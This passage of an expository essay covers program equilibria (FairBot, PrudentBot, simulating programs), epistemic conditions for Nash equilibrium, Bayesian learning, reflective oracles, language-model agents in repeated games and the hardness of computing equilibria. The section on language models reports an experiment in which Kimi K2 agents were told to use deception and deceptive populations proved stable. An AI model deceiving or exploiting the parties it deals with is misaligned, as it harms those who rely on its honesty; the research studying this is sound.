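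Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which is DUPOC with the two actions swapped. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default, because the argument for DUPOC carries over and lets them prove that they will both defect.

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch and colleagues give the example of a CUPOD that considers only proofs of up to ten characters. It cooperates with a program that always defects, because even the proof that this program defects is too long. A limit of a billion characters would be more than enough. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a limit, which implies that two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium,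 since a player could earn more than 3 only by defecting against a cooperator, which FairBot's design rules out.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. However, no program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

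### Cooperating by simulation

Proofs about another program may be impossible to find in practice, especially if that program is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed that simulation can work if a program cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with its own code as input and copies the result.

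When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, so the probability that the chain lasts beyond n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The average length is 1/ε, or ten programs if ε is 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that action, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

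The value of ε also has to be small enough that nobody gains by submitting something else. Suppose one player submits the simulating program and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability q. The simulating program will then cooperate with probability r = ε + (1 − ε)q. The other player's expected payoff is 3qr + 5(1 − q)r + (1 − q)(1 − r), which simplifies to

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

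Full cooperation, q = 1, gives 3. The slope of the curve at that point is 1 − 3ε, and the curve bends downwards, so no lower q does better as long as ε is at most 1/3. With ε = 1/2, a program that cooperates half the time would get 3.125. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator gives only 4, and the limit there is 2/3.

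The table shows what each program earns with the payoffs used here, if ε is 0.1 and proof searches have no length limit.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against a program that always defects | Against its exact copy | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulating program | 3 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

Oesterheld's later paper shows that the simulating and proof-based programs cooperate with one another, and it is the source of the simulating program's score against FairBot. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment to cooperate with the simulating program, because that program occasionally cooperates even with a program that always defects. This compatibility is an advantage over CliqueBot, since two designers who want to cooperate don't have to agree on a method.

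Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit when ε is small. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this with a sequence of random numbers. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, giving them the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front. Their counts are lower, so the process must end. The simulations also give the program a whole history of moves, as in a repeated game, which it can use to punish whoever defected first.

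If the programs all use the same random sequence, they can achieve any payoffs that the folk theorem allows in a repeated game. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's method can.

They illustrate the problem with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9, but one pirate acting alone can't stop a defector this way. If the first pirate's program defects three times in four, each of the others sees a defection in simulation with probability 3/4. Their simulations are independent, so both hire a lawyer only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 he would get by cooperating. If the others punished him by defecting instead of hiring a lawyer,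 he would still average about 10.66. With shared randomness, the other two could respond together.

### Partial transparency

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) put the theory of proof-based programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also determined what happens when DUPOC plays against CUPOD, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open.

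Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DUPOC's code into CUPOD's, and vice versa. So when the two programs meet, they must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

Agents can rarely read each other's full code, so Duclaux and colleagues also study partial transparency, where a program receives only the probabilities that its opponent is one program or another. Their version of DUPOC adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a threshold set by how cautious it is meant to be. Unlike the original, this version can be exploited by a defector, because the probabilities it receives may favor the wrong programs.

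Partial information helps only if it reveals how the other program will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change its program's action without changing what the other player observes, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. For example, if two companies know that their agents share a base model, but either could secretly instruct its agent to defect, that knowledge gives neither a reason to cooperate. An evidential decision theorist might still see the shared model as a reason to cooperate, but only if the companies' instructions were also likely to match.

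Duclaux and colleagues then calculated the equilibria among eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups.

| Type of equilibrium | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 61% | 1.5 |
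| No cooperation | 0% | 0 |

DUPOC was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In simulations where programs with above-average payoffs became more common, every population reached full cooperation from its random starting point.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs information about their opponents and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. In one set of simulations, the information concerned the opponent's behaviour, and programs required 80 per cent confidence before cooperating. At a transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. If programs required only 50 per cent confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. If they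 required certainty, cooperation needed full transparency.

These thresholds apply to one small set of programs. They also depend on the outcome of a few pairings, which is unknown because of an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with the other possible outcome, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

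### Language models that write the programs

People wrote the programs in most of this research. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand and write them. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was still 84 per cent after they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name.

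Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and could read its opponent's code. After seeing the results and the opponent's program, each agent wrote a new program, for ten generations in all. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The honest agents lost only a moderate amount of payoff to the others.

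Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to work out which types of agent would spread in a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and can gain by taking the other player's coins. The agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in that game.

The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first generation and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on rules like Tit-for-Tat, which responds to the opponent's past actions and doesn't need to read code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that language models can understand strategic code, but weaker evidence that reading it made the programs cooperate. A one-round Prisoner's Dilemma would be a better test, because each program would have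 only the other's code to respond to.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses language models to improve agents' programs. A model rewrites one agent's code as a best response to the other agent's code, using feedback from the payoffs and from tests of whether the code runs, and then does the same for the other agent. Code is easier for another agent to interpret than the millions of parameters in a neural network. The method worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. In those games the players mostly want the same thing, so the results don't show whether the method would find programs that cooperate when each player is tempted to defect.

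### Which program to submit

An equilibrium theorist can accept almost everything in this research on programs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, and transparency explains why that game has cooperative equilibria when the original doesn't. But the larger game also has many other equilibria. Two programs that always defect, for example, are still in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the larger game in the same way, however transparent the programs are to each other.

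The unequal arrangement from the repeated game, in which one player always cooperates and the other defects half the time, can also be an equilibrium between programs. Suppose the row player submits a program that defects half the time if it can prove that the column player's program will always cooperate, and otherwise always defects. The column player would do better to accept this arrangement and average 1.5 than to refuse and get 1. But if the column player submits a program with the same rule, neither program can find the proof it needs, and both players get 1.

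Barasz and colleagues recognised this problem, noting that programs like FairBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game but don't provide a way to resolve it. The simulated populations of Duclaux and colleagues did settle on cooperation, but none of the eight programs could randomise, so none could make a demand like this one. Reading the other program doesn't solve the problem either, because the players must choose their programs before the programs can read each other. The row player should make the demand only if she expects the column player to submit a program that will accept it.

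## What players must know about each other, and whether they can learn it

A player who submits a program needs some idea of what the other player will submit, just as a hunter needs some idea of whether the other will go for the stag. Equilibrium theorists and Bayesians agree on this but disagree about how much players can know of each other's expectations. Players who know enough about these expectations must be in equilibrium, but otherwise they may reasonably do something else.

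### Knowledge that guarantees an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, looked for the least players would have to know. "Knowing" a fact here means giving it probability 1. Players have mutual knowledge of a fact if they all know it. They have common knowledge of it if they also all know that they all know it, and so on without end.

| Players | Conditions | What forms an equilibrium |
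|---|---|---|
| Any number | Each is rational and knows their own payoffs and the others' choices | The choices |
| Two | Mutual knowledge of the payoffs, of rationality and of the conjectures | The conjectures |
| Three or more | Mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality, common knowledge of the conjectures, and a common prior | The conjectures, which agree about each player |

The result for choices follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium. A rational player who knows what the others will do chooses a best response to it, and if everyone does so, the choices are best responses to one another. Nobody has to know that anyone else is rational. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, the Hi-Lo game, both players choose Low and each is certain that the other will. Yet the row player thinks there is an even chance that the column player's beliefs about her make Low an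 irrational choice for him.

Players rarely know each other's choices in advance, so the other two results concern conjectures. The proof for two players, here called Rowena and Colin, is short.

1. Take any action of Rowena's that Colin thinks possible.
2. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, knows her conjecture about him, and knows that she is rational. He can therefore think an action possible only if it is a best response to her conjecture.
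3. By the same reasoning, every action of Colin's that Rowena thinks possible is a best response to his conjecture about her.
4. Treat Colin's conjecture as a mixed strategy for Rowena, and hers as a mixed strategy for him. Each mixes only best responses to the other, so together they are a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the two hunters from earlier are both rational. She thinks he is 70 per cent likely to choose Stag, so she chooses it too. He thinks she is only 60 per cent likely to choose Stag, so he chooses Hare. If she learned his conjecture and knew he was rational, she would realise he was going to choose Hare and could no longer think Stag 70 per cent likely. If both hunters know each other's conjectures and know the other is rational, they must both be certain the other will choose Stag, both be certain the other will choose Hare, or both think the other is exactly two-thirds likely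 to choose Stag. Even then, only their conjectures have to be in equilibrium. If both conjectures are two-thirds, one hunter may still hunt stag while the other hunts hare.

### A third player who sees a pattern

With three players, a conjecture covers the combined actions of the other two, so the common prior matters. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's counterexamples, Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies while a third player, Matt, decides whether to bet on them. The bet pays Matt 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't, while declining it pays 2. Matt's decision doesn't affect the other two players' payoffs.

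In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time. The coins then match half the time, the bet is worth 1.5, and Matt declines it. But if Matt thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and also that the two will match three times in four, the bet is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to show heads or tails, and both expect Matt to bet.

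All of this can be common knowledge, along with everyone's rationality. The players also agree that Rowena and Colin will each show heads with probability one half and that Matt will bet. Those three strategies are not an equilibrium, because Matt should decline to bet against two independent coins. The players lack a common prior. Rowena thinks Colin's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails whichever side she shows, and he thinks the same of hers, so neither sees any link between the coins. Matt does see a link, which he couldn't if he had started from the same probabilities as they did.

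A similar example shows that, even with a common prior, mutual knowledge of the conjectures isn't enough for three players. Adding any finite number of levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" doesn't make it enough. Two players don't need a common prior, so the earlier objections to it matter more in larger groups.

### Why defenders and critics both cite the paper

Many theorists had assumed that equilibrium depends on common knowledge. Aumann had written in 1987 that at least the model must be common knowledge, or the analysis would be incoherent. He and Brandenburger later withdrew this claim. With two players, one level of knowledge is enough, so a defender of equilibrium no longer faces an apparently endless regress. The conditions also don't rule out any Nash equilibrium, since for each one there is some situation that satisfies them.

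Critics point to what the players have to know at that one level. Common knowledge of rationality alone leaves every rationalizable action open, including both actions in the Stag Hunt. Adding knowledge of what the other player expects gives an equilibrium, but nothing in the definition of rationality provides that knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger concede that knowing what others will do is a strong assumption, and ask whether anyone can know what others think. Their example is a woman buying a car who has seen the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her, though they say they don't want to make too much of this story.

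The example works because the salesman has met many customers. It supports equilibrium in the same way as Nash's mass-action argument and, like that argument, is little help to two strangers. Aumann and Brandenburger describe their framework as a language for talking about what players do and believe, and didn't intend it as advice. It leaves open why players act as they do and whether they should. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident while knowing nothing about each other. The paper doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows the need to examine how players could come to know one another's expectations.

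### Learning from repeated play

Strangers may be able to learn what to expect from each other by playing repeatedly. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who each know their own payoffs, start with a private belief about the other's strategy for the whole repeated game, update it by Bayes' rule, and always play a best response to it. They proved that if each player's initial belief gives some positive probability to the strategy the other is really using (a "grain of truth"), the players will eventually predict each other's play accurately and come arbitrarily close to playing an equilibrium of the repeated game. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs, or that the other is rational.

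For example, suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Each player thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other chooses by tossing a coin every round, and a 20 per cent chance that the other uses grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for ever.

| Strategy | Worth against grim trigger | Worth against a coin-tosser | Expected value |
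|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until the other defects, then defect | 30 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Defect from the start | 14 | 30 | 26.8 |

The best response to this belief is to cooperate until the other player defects, which is grim trigger. Each player therefore uses a strategy to which the other assigned a probability of 20 per cent. Each time the other cooperates, the odds in favour of grim trigger double, because a coin-tosser cooperates only half the time.

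| Times the other has cooperated | Probability of grim trigger | Forecast of cooperation next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The general proof has the same two stages. First, a 1962 result on Bayesian updating by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the players' forecasts approach the true probabilities. Second, players who best-respond to nearly correct forecasts are close to an equilibrium. They may still be wrong about what would follow moves that nobody makes. In the example, neither player ever sees how the other would react to a defection. But everyone can see who has deviated, so there is an equilibrium with the same course of play in which the others would react as the would-be deviator feared. Meulemans and colleagues restate the theorem for agents that, unlike their embedded agents,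 don't model themselves.

Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their initial beliefs. If each had assigned grim trigger a probability of 10 per cent instead of 20, cooperating at first would have been worth 27.5 and defecting 28.4, so both would have defected in every round.

### How strong the condition is

The players who started at 10 per cent also lack a grain of truth, because neither considered that the other might always defect. Each sees the other defect in the first round, when a grim-trigger player would have cooperated, and concludes that the other must be tossing a coin. Each keeps forecasting an even chance of cooperation for ever, although the other never cooperates.

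Their beliefs give some probability to ten or a thousand defections in a row, but none to an endless run. Kalai and Lehrer's exact condition, absolute continuity, rules this out. Each player's belief must give positive probability to anything that has a positive probability of happening, including events that take for ever. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, note that this is a fairly mild requirement when a game has a fixed number of rounds. It is much stronger in an infinite game, because it covers events that nobody could observe in finite time.

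The requirement is strict, as a forum post, *Fixed points in mortal population games*, points out, but the post is wrong to say that learning fails whenever it isn't met. Suppose an opponent in Matching Pennies shows heads 60 per cent of the time, and a player starts by treating every percentage as equally likely. She gives probability zero to any exact figure, including the true one, but her forecasts still approach 60 per cent. The two players who kept defecting reached an equilibrium without learning anything, since permanent defection is an equilibrium and their forecasts never improved.

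### Rational strategies that nobody expected

Open-mindedness can prevent players from satisfying the condition. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that in many repeated games, if players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense and they best-respond to those beliefs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played.

Matching Pennies shows why. Suppose the column player can learn to predict any row-player strategy in a large set. If the row player uses one of these strategies, the column player will eventually predict every move and win every round. The row player could break even on average by tossing a coin. So no strategy in the set is a good response to this opponent, and a rational row player will choose one outside it. Enlarging the set doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the larger set.

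Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result. For a large class of games, players' beliefs cannot meet three conditions at once: that they are diverse, that they allow players to learn each other's strategies, and that the strategies considered include the players' best responses. The set of strategies considered may contain some that randomise, but one of the conditions requires that, for each of these, the set also contain a deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising strategy had a fair chance of taking.

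Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that players only have to be able to learn the play that rational opponents actually produce, not every strategy in the set. This is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. The difficulty remains in games where every player would earn less than their security level by committing to one action and letting the others respond. In Matching Pennies, such a commitment earns −1 and the security level is 0. In the Stag Hunt, committing to Stag earns 4 and the security level is 2, so the hunters may be able to learn.

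Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a more troubling result for games like Matching Pennies: rational players who are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to an equilibrium. Foster and Young created this uncertainty by adding a small random amount to each payoff. A rational player randomises only if two actions are worth exactly the same, and with random payoffs the chance of an exact tie is zero, so rational players will not randomise. But if a player who doesn't randomise becomes predictable, the opponent can win every round, and the player should then change strategy.

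This is consistent with Harsanyi's defence of mixed equilibria, although that defence also relied on small private differences in payoff. Harsanyi's players had preferences that could change every day, so yesterday's choice revealed nothing about today's. Foster and Young's random amounts stay fixed throughout the game, so the players get no new private information as they play.

### Reflective oracles

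Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply to a set of strategies if players could give some weight to every strategy in the set and still find their best responses inside it. The grain-of-truth problem is to find such a set that is large enough to be interesting. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which every strategy is grim trigger with a planned round for the first defection, which may be never. A player who expects the other to defect in round 20 should defect in round 19, and that strategy is also in the set. But the set suits only one game and leaves out almost everything an opponent might do.

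A natural larger set contains every strategy that a computer program could carry out. But a program can't generally predict all other programs, because running them may take forever and they may be trying to predict it in turn.

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way round this in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, which may toss coins and may consult the oracle themselves. The question is always whether a given program will produce a given output with a probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. (For a program that might run for ever without an output, the oracle shares out the missing probability among the possible outputs.)

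This is possible because the oracle may sometimes answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more than 50 per cent likely to show heads, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes makes it show tails and a definite no makes it show heads, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program shows heads with a probability of exactly 50 per cent, and in that case random answers are allowed. An extension of the fixed-point theorem that Nash used in 1950 guarantees that an oracle can be consistent in this way about all programs at once.

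Suppose the players can use any strategy that a program with access to the oracle could carry out. A player can query the oracle to find which of two actions has the higher expected payoff, without running anyone else's program. This procedure is also a program that uses the oracle, so the best response is one of the allowed strategies. A program can use the oracle in the same way to calculate a belief that gives some weight to every allowed strategy.

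Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this in 2016 to give the first solution for a rich set of strategies. They concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in, and didn't fully prove that Kalai and Lehrer's original theorem applied. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) supplied that proof. In Matching Pennies, Bayesian players with these beliefs who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing each side about half the time. A Bayesian never needs to randomise, but when heads and tails are worth exactly the same, the oracle's random answer determines the choice.

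The construction avoids Nachbar's result because it violates the condition on randomising strategies. One strategy in the set uses a list of all programs. In round t, it queries the oracle for what the t-th program would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic program is on the list, and in the round that matches its position, it takes an action that this strategy would never take.

Wyeth and colleagues reply to Foster and Young that their own players' payoffs can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. This reply is valid, but it makes the equilibrium depend on a delicate balance that the oracle maintains. Players without an oracle would need another source of exact ties.

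### Unknown games and a shared oracle

Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who know neither the game nor that other players exist. Ordinary Bayesian players may never learn here, because a player who thinks an experiment might be disastrous will never try it. The paper's players therefore use Thompson sampling: each picks one hypothesis about its surroundings at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any game that a computer could run, the probability that each player is within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1.

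These strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge on the right answer, but it can't compute how close any of them is. The oracle is therefore closer to ordinary computation than it first seems, though this doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

A more serious limitation is that all the players must consult the same oracle. When several consistent answers are possible, the oracle determines which one they all use. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify. They tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Gintis also appealed to culture to defend the common prior. In both cases, the players start the game sharing something they could not have learned by playing it.

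The proof also gives little support for playing an equilibrium from the first round. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian whose strategy is private to do so. They would expect a Bayesian to choose paper against an opponent who has usually played rock in similar games.

### Agents that sample one hypothesis

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, adapts the theory to language models, which choose words partly at random. Kang argues that the assumption that agents always take the best action therefore fits them poorly. Kang instead assumes that an agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, with probabilities given by its current belief, and plays a best response to it.

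This lowers the agent's expected payoff only slightly once the agent is nearly sure. If payoffs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two separate draws would give different hypotheses. For an agent that gives one hypothesis a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, the expected loss is at most 1 − 0.9² − 0.1², or 0.18. At 99 per cent, the limit is about 0.02.

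Kang proves that such agents eventually play almost as they would in some equilibrium of the rest of the game, given four assumptions:

- The game is not one of those, like Matching Pennies, where Norman found that the difficulty remains.
- Each agent chooses from a finite menu of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy.
- The evidence eventually rules out every hypothesis that would call for different play.
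- The agent carries out the plan it has chosen.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the opponent's true strategy is on the menu. The opponent is learning too, so its true strategy includes how it will revise its beliefs and what it will draw at random. Kang is right that all this counts as one fixed strategy for the whole game, but the menu still has to include it, and finding beliefs that contain the strategies of other learners is the grain-of-truth problem. Sampling can also lead to poor outcomes before the agents are sure of each other's strategies. Two agents who gave grim trigger a probability of 20 per cent, as in the earlier example, would each defect in the first round four times in five, so only one pair in 25 would start with both cooperating.

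Kang tested the idea with pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, in five repeated games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of price promotions and a market where sellers can cheat on quality. Each setting had 20 pairs, and each pair played at least 200 rounds. The copies either chose an action directly, predicted the opponent's next action and responded to it, or picked a strategy for the opponent from a menu and compared long-term plans against it. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched each standard, given as a range across the five games.

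| Standard | Direct choice | Predict next action | Sample a strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative pattern | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| The cooperative pattern, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The standard of "any equilibrium action" is easy to meet, since both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The sharp difference is in the cooperative patterns, which fits Kang's theory. An agent that looks only one round ahead will always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however well it predicts the opponent.

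But in the tests of cooperation, the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect the opponent to follow it. Kang calls this a test of whether agents can carry out a cooperative strategy once they have favourable beliefs. Both agents were also copies of one model and chose from the same menu. The experiment is good evidence that planning helps agents keep to an equilibrium they already expect, but weak evidence that agents from different developers would learn to expect the same one.

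### From ideal learners to real agents

The convergence theorems concern the long run, and real agents may not play for long enough. The example with grim trigger needed only ten rounds because each player considered just two possibilities. An agent that considers all programs has to divide its belief among far more. Suppose it gives the opponent's program a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is typical for a program that takes 1,000 binary digits to write down, and gives most of the rest to the hypothesis that the opponent tosses a coin each round. Each correct prediction doubles the odds in favour of the program, so the program becomes the likelier explanation after about 1,000 rounds. The agent might predict almost as well much sooner by using a simpler hypothesis, but the theorems don't guarantee that one exists.

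Real opponents also change in ways that a belief about a fixed strategy may miss. For example, a company can replace the model behind its agent halfway through a negotiation. A player could in principle include such replacements among its hypotheses, but it would then have even more to learn.

Researchers could test these conditions more directly with software than with people. They could record each agent's forecast before every round and compare it with what the other agent did. They could also copy both agents mid-game, make one copy deviate, and see whether it earned more than the original. If it did, the agents were not in equilibrium. Neither test requires knowing the agents' strategies.

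A test of learning rather than shared training would need agents from different developers, with no common menu or suggested pattern. They would play the Stag Hunt, where Norman's result does not rule out learning, and Matching Pennies with small fixed changes to the payoffs, where Foster and Young's result predicts that learning will fail. If the agents could forecast each other's play accurately after a few dozen rounds, that would be strong evidence that agents that deal with each other regularly can realistically reach equilibrium. If their forecasts were still poor after thousands of rounds, Kadane and Larkey's advice to act on the best available conjecture would be the better guide, even in a long relationship.

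## Whether an equilibrium can be computed or reached by adjustment

Anyone can find the three equilibria of the Stag Hunt by hand. But when each player has hundreds of actions, a computer may be unable to find even one equilibrium, although Nash proved that one exists. A player can follow advice to play an equilibrium only by computing one or reaching one through trial and error.

### Equilibria that computers can find quickly

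In a two-player zero-sum game, let u(a, b) be the row player's payoff and x(a) the probability she gives to action a. To find her equilibrium strategy, she looks for the probabilities that make a number v as large as possible, subject to one condition for each of the column player's actions b:

sum over a of x(a) × u(a, b) ≥ v.

The highest v she can reach is the value of the game. Finding it means solving a linear program, a problem in which every condition limits a sum of unknowns, each multiplied by a known number. A computer can solve a linear program in polynomial time, which means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists use this as a rough test of whether a problem is practical to solve.

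The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are also linear, even when the game is not zero-sum. If two players have 50 actions each, there are 2,500 unknown probabilities p(a, b) and 4,900 conditions, which a computer can handle easily. This approach requires listing every action. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) gives hardness results for games in which players instead choose points from a many-sided geometric region.

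In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so p(a, b) must equal x(a) × y(b), where x(a) is the row player's probability for a and y(b) is the column player's probability for b. Multiplying these two unknowns makes the problem nonlinear. With two players, it becomes linear again once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability, but with 50 actions each there are about 10³⁰ combinations of actions used to try. The Lemke–Howson algorithm searches more efficiently, but it still takes exponential time on some games.

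### A path whose other end must exist

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. NP-completeness doesn't suit the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium, because part of what makes NP-complete problems hard is that they may have no solution. Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a class called PPAD for a kind of problem that always has a solution.

PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into the following one. In a building with finitely many rooms, each room has at most one door in and at most one door out. A walker starts in a room with a door out but no door in. She can never return to a room, because the starting room has no door in and every other room she has visited has only the one she already used. Her path must therefore end somewhere. Her task is to find a room where any path ends, or a room other than her own starting room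 where one begins. If the building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms and a short program computes each room's neighbours, such a room still exists, but a walker who visits a billion rooms a second might need 40 trillion years to reach it.

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be treated as following a path to its end. We can divide the space of all combinations of mixed strategies into tiny cells and label each corner with the direction in which dissatisfied players would shift their strategies. The labels define a path from cell to cell, which ends at a cell whose corners point in conflicting directions, where no player can gain much by changing strategy.

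Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse in 2006: any building of this kind can be turned into a game whose equilibria show where a path ends. Their construction uses small games that do arithmetic, such as multiplication. Suppose players X, Y and Z choose "go" with probabilities x, y and z, and otherwise stop. A fourth player, W, earns xy by stopping and z by going, and Z earns more by doing the opposite of W. If z were above xy, W would go, Z would stop, and z would be 0. If z were below xy, W would stop, Z would go, and z would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so z = xy in equilibrium. Combining enough of these small games produces one that carries out a whole computation.

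Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that the original proof needed four players and that two teams soon reduced this to three. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved the result for two players, which surprised many researchers because two-player equilibria are simpler in other ways. For example, their probabilities are always fractions if the payoffs are fractions, whereas equilibria with three players may need irrational probabilities.

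None of this proves that a fast method is impossible. Such a proof would also settle the most famous open question in complexity theory by showing that P ≠ NP. AI systems solved several old problems in the field in 2026, but they did not settle whether a fast method exists. As late as November, *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) still treated PPAD-completeness as the standard result on two-player equilibria.

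Checking whether a game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, so players who have found one in a large game may be unable to tell whether they have a selection problem.

### How close players can get

Players may not need an exact equilibrium. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, with payoffs between 0 and 1, nobody can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found in 2003 that there is always one in which each player chooses with equal probability from a short list of actions. The list's length is proportional to log n/ε², where n is the number of actions available. For a fixed ε, trying every list takes roughly n^(log n) steps. This is much faster than exponential time but still impractical, since n = 1,000 gives about 10³⁰ steps with logarithms to base 2.

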